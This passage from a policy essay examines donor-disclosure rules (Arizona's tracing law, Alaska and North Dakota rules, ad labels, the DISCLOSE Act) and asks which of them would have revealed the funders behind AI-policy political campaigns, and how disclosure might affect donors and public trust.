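The word "should" matters because the court noticed a gap in the law. Donors of money have to say where it came from only if the group spending it asks them in writing, and nothing in the law expressly requires the group to ask. The right to refuse also lets a group spend the refusers' money on salaries and policy work and everyone else's on ads, much as Anthropic's restricted gifts may have freed other donors' money for elections.

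The law has mostly held up in court. The Arizona Supreme Court upheld most of it in June 2026, but the plaintiffs may still try to show that fear of threats or harassment discourages their own donors, according to the court's summary for the public (Arizona Supreme Court, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court rejected a conservative group's First Amendment challenge, News From The States reported in *Arizona’s voter-approved dark money law defeats First Amendment challenge in appellate ruling* (2026). Other challenges remain, according to *Federal Court Upholds Landmark Campaign Finance Transparency Law in Arizona* by Campaign Legal Center, whose affiliate represents the law's sponsor. They include a suit by Republican legislative leaders, which the state's high court allowed to proceed in 2025, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona’s ‘dark money’ law faces challenge from Republican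 lawmakers*.

Alaska has a similar rule. According to Ballotpedia (2026), it requires people and organisations that contribute more than $2,000 a year out of money they received from others to disclose the true source. The US Supreme Court left the rule in place in November 2024 (Anchorage Daily News, 2024). A 2026 ballot measure posed a greater threat. According to its official wording, it would repeal the rule along with the state's ranked-choice voting (Alaska Division of Elections, 2026), so voters could not use it to end ranked-choice voting and keep the disclosure rule.

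North Dakota's Article XIV, which voters added to the state constitution in 2018, has broader wording. It gives people a right to know the "ultimate and true source" of spending above $200 to influence elections or state government action, so it covers lobbying campaigns that Arizona's law doesn't. But the legislature's implementing law defined the true source as a person who gave money *solely* for that purpose, so a donor who also supports a group's research could argue that the definition doesn't apply.

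There is little evidence on whether tracing reveals new names. In October 2024, Alaska's regulator ordered an investigation into how Families of the Last Frontier, which had raised more than $370,000 to help conservative candidates, was reporting its donors. A tracing rule therefore doesn't guarantee that groups will comply. The food companies that hid behind their trade association in Washington State are good evidence that donors find other ways to give when disclosure would hurt them. Tracing would close that route, but donors could still pay for policy ads and lobbying that election laws don't cover.

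Even with a high reporting threshold, large sums are hard to hide by splitting gifts among donors. Public First Action would have needed at least 4,860 donors to raise $24.3 million without any of them exceeding a $5,000 threshold. Build American AI would have needed 10,000 to account for the $50 million it said it had. Unless either group has a very large number of mid-sized donors, a tracing law that covered its spending would reveal at least one donor.

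### Labels, and the gap in federal law

Unlike tracing reports, ad labels show donors' names to viewers. San Francisco requires ads to name a committee's top donors and, if one of those donors is itself a committee, that committee's top donors. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block the rule in *No on E, San Franciscans Opposing the Affordable v. David Chiu* (2023).

The legal fight has since moved to Alaska, whose supreme court upheld small fines on the Alaska Policy Forum in February 2026. The group had published news releases, opinion pieces and a video against ranked-choice voting without a "paid for by" statement, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of campaign ad disclosure statements* (2026). In July the group asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case and decide, among other questions, whether requiring speakers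 to name donors on the communication itself serves an important enough interest, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Alaska Policy Forum v. Alaska Public Offices Commission* (2026). If the justices took the case and ruled for the group, donor labels on political messages would be vulnerable to challenge in every state, while donor reports filed with regulators might survive.

Labels may have little effect even where they are legal. In the Erickson experiment, listing the top donors cut the ad's effect by between zero and several points, and viewers ignored the warning that the group kept its donors secret. On a Leading the Future ad, most viewers would learn more, and faster, from a line reading "funded mainly by AI investors and executives" than from the donors' names. But a regulator would have to decide who counts as an AI investor, and both sides would fight over the wording.

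Recent versions of the federal DISCLOSE Act would require groups that spend $10,000 or more on election ads to report their donors of $10,000 or more within 24 hours. They would also trace money transferred between groups and require video ads to list the top five funders. A group could pay for its election ads from a separate account and name only that account's donors, so Anthropic's restricted gifts would still not appear. The bill passed the House in 2010 but fell one vote short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. A 2022 version got 49 Senate votes. If Congress passed it, the FEC would need enough members to enforce it.

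Federal disclosure rules leave out influencers who are paid to post about politics. The Federal Trade Commission makes influencers disclose payments for endorsing products, but its rules don't cover political messages. The FEC regulates ads that campaigns pay to place online, but doesn't make an influencer say that a campaign paid for a post. California and Texas have adopted rules requiring that disclosure for election content. Build American AI's scripts about China concerned AI policy in general, so even a national version of those rules would probably not have covered them.

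### Does disclosure scare off small donors?

*Disclosing Disclosure* (Carpenter, Primo and two colleagues, 2014) describes an attempt to measure how telling donors about disclosure affects giving. In 2012, the researchers asked 1,063 general-election candidates for Congress to post a notice on their donation pages for two weeks in September. It would have told people that the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone giving $200 or more would appear in searchable online databases. The researchers planned to compare donations to campaigns that posted the notice with donations to those that didn't.

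Only 78 campaigns replied and 21 agreed, so the experiment never ran. Just one of the 21 candidates was an incumbent, and on average they won 13 percent of the vote. Carpenter and colleagues took this as a sign that serious candidates feared the truth would cost them money.

That is possible, but the evidence is weak. About 93 percent of the campaigns never replied, and a campaign manager two months from an election has little reason to answer a professor's email on any subject. Campaigns that explained their refusal mentioned the risk of scaring off donors, but also a lack of staff, technical obstacles and objections to disclosure. Candidates with little chance of winning had less to lose, but they also had more time to reply. Even with more replies, the design would have been flawed because campaigns would have chosen for themselves whether to post the notice. A researcher could avoid both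 problems by working with one large fundraising platform and showing the notice to a random half of its visitors.

The surveys that Carpenter and colleagues review are more informative. In a 2009 survey by Carpenter, 82 percent of people favoured disclosure, but 56 percent opposed it if it meant publishing their own name, address and occupation, and 71 percent if it meant naming their employer. A majority said they would think twice before giving to a ballot campaign that would publish their name and address. In a survey experiment, Raymond La Raja found that disclosure discouraged gifts most among people who disagreed politically with relatives or coworkers. Someone at an AI company who favours strict rules could easily be in that position. Survey answers may exaggerate how much disclosure deters donors, but it is believable that it deters some.

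Paperwork can also discourage small groups. Jeffrey Milyo asked 255 people to fill in real state disclosure forms. They completed only 41 percent of the tasks correctly, and nobody got a whole form right.

These are good arguments against publishing the home address of somebody who gave $200, but poor arguments for hiding the identity of somebody who gave $5 million. Federal law requires disclosure of donors to candidates starting at around $200, while Arizona's law starts above $5,000. A high threshold exempts nearly all small donors but still covers the large donations that are important in AI politics, where four people supplied almost all of Leading the Future's funds.

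### Which measure would have caught what

Each measure would have caught some of the concealment in the AI campaigns and missed the rest.

| What the public couldn't easily see | What would have revealed it | What would have changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The donors behind the $24.3 million that Public First Action gave its super PACs | A federal tracing law such as the DISCLOSE Act | State tracing laws, since these were federal races |
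| Building the Future's donors, before the vote | Donor reports within 24 hours of spending | Tracing on the FEC's usual timetable |
| The donors behind Build American AI's ads on AI policy | A federal law as broad as North Dakota's Article XIV | The DISCLOSE Act, unless an ad dealt with a candidate |
| Build American AI's payments to influencers | Labels on paid posts about policy as well as elections | Influencer rules limited to elections |
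| OpenAI's role, for the groups its coalition recruited | The funder's name in the text of every recruiting email | Tracing, since the state already had the name |
| Open Philanthropy's support for congressional fellows | A notice to each office that takes a fellow | Any donor law, since the grants were already public |
| The AI interests behind ads that never mention AI | A label saying what business the donors are in | A bare list of names |
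| Who made the ads for Think Big and American Mission | Reports that name subcontractors | Any donor law |

Voluntary disclosure, which needs no legislation, could have revealed most of these. Public First Action and Build American AI could each ask donors for permission to name them, and publish the share of its money that comes from those who refuse. Donors with a real reason for privacy could stay anonymous, and outsiders would learn whether the unnamed money is 5 percent of the budget or 60 percent.

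A group could also keep its donors anonymous but disclose what matters most, which is how much of its money came from people or companies with a large financial stake in AI. An outside accountant could check the donor list and publish the figure. That would have answered OpenAI's question about Encode, and it would help voters judge either network. A large stake would be hard to define, though, since many wealthy Americans own shares in companies that build AI.

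### Would people trust the rules more?

Disclosure could lower trust by showing people things they dislike. Some experiments on openness found no gain in trust, and De Fine Licht's work suggests that openness about painful tradeoffs can reduce it. The effect of donor disclosure on trust in AI rules probably depends on how much hidden money people already suspect.

In an invented example, hidden money helped pass three of every ten AI rules. People give a rule 80 points out of 100 for trust if they think its funding was open and 40 if they think it was secret. Disclosing every donor raises average trust from 60 to 68 if people had assumed that half of the rules had secret backers, but lowers it from 76 to 68 if they had assumed only one in ten.

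Americans are generally suspicious of special interests, which suggests that many assume there is a lot of hidden money. But only 9 percent had heard of Leading the Future in April 2026, so few can have been thinking of a particular AI rule. Reporters also cover surprising donors and ignore dull ones, so in the first years after a disclosure law people would mostly hear about the worst of what it revealed. Trust therefore seems more likely to fall than rise at first.

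Trust would not fall equally for every rule. In the example, people had given all ten rules the same score, but seven end up at 80 points and three at 40. A law like SB 1119, which went through open hearings and whose main corporate supporter was publicly known, would gain from the comparison. If a law's supporters were found to include a competitor of the companies it regulates, the law would lose trust, and legislators would be less likely to believe its sponsors the next time.
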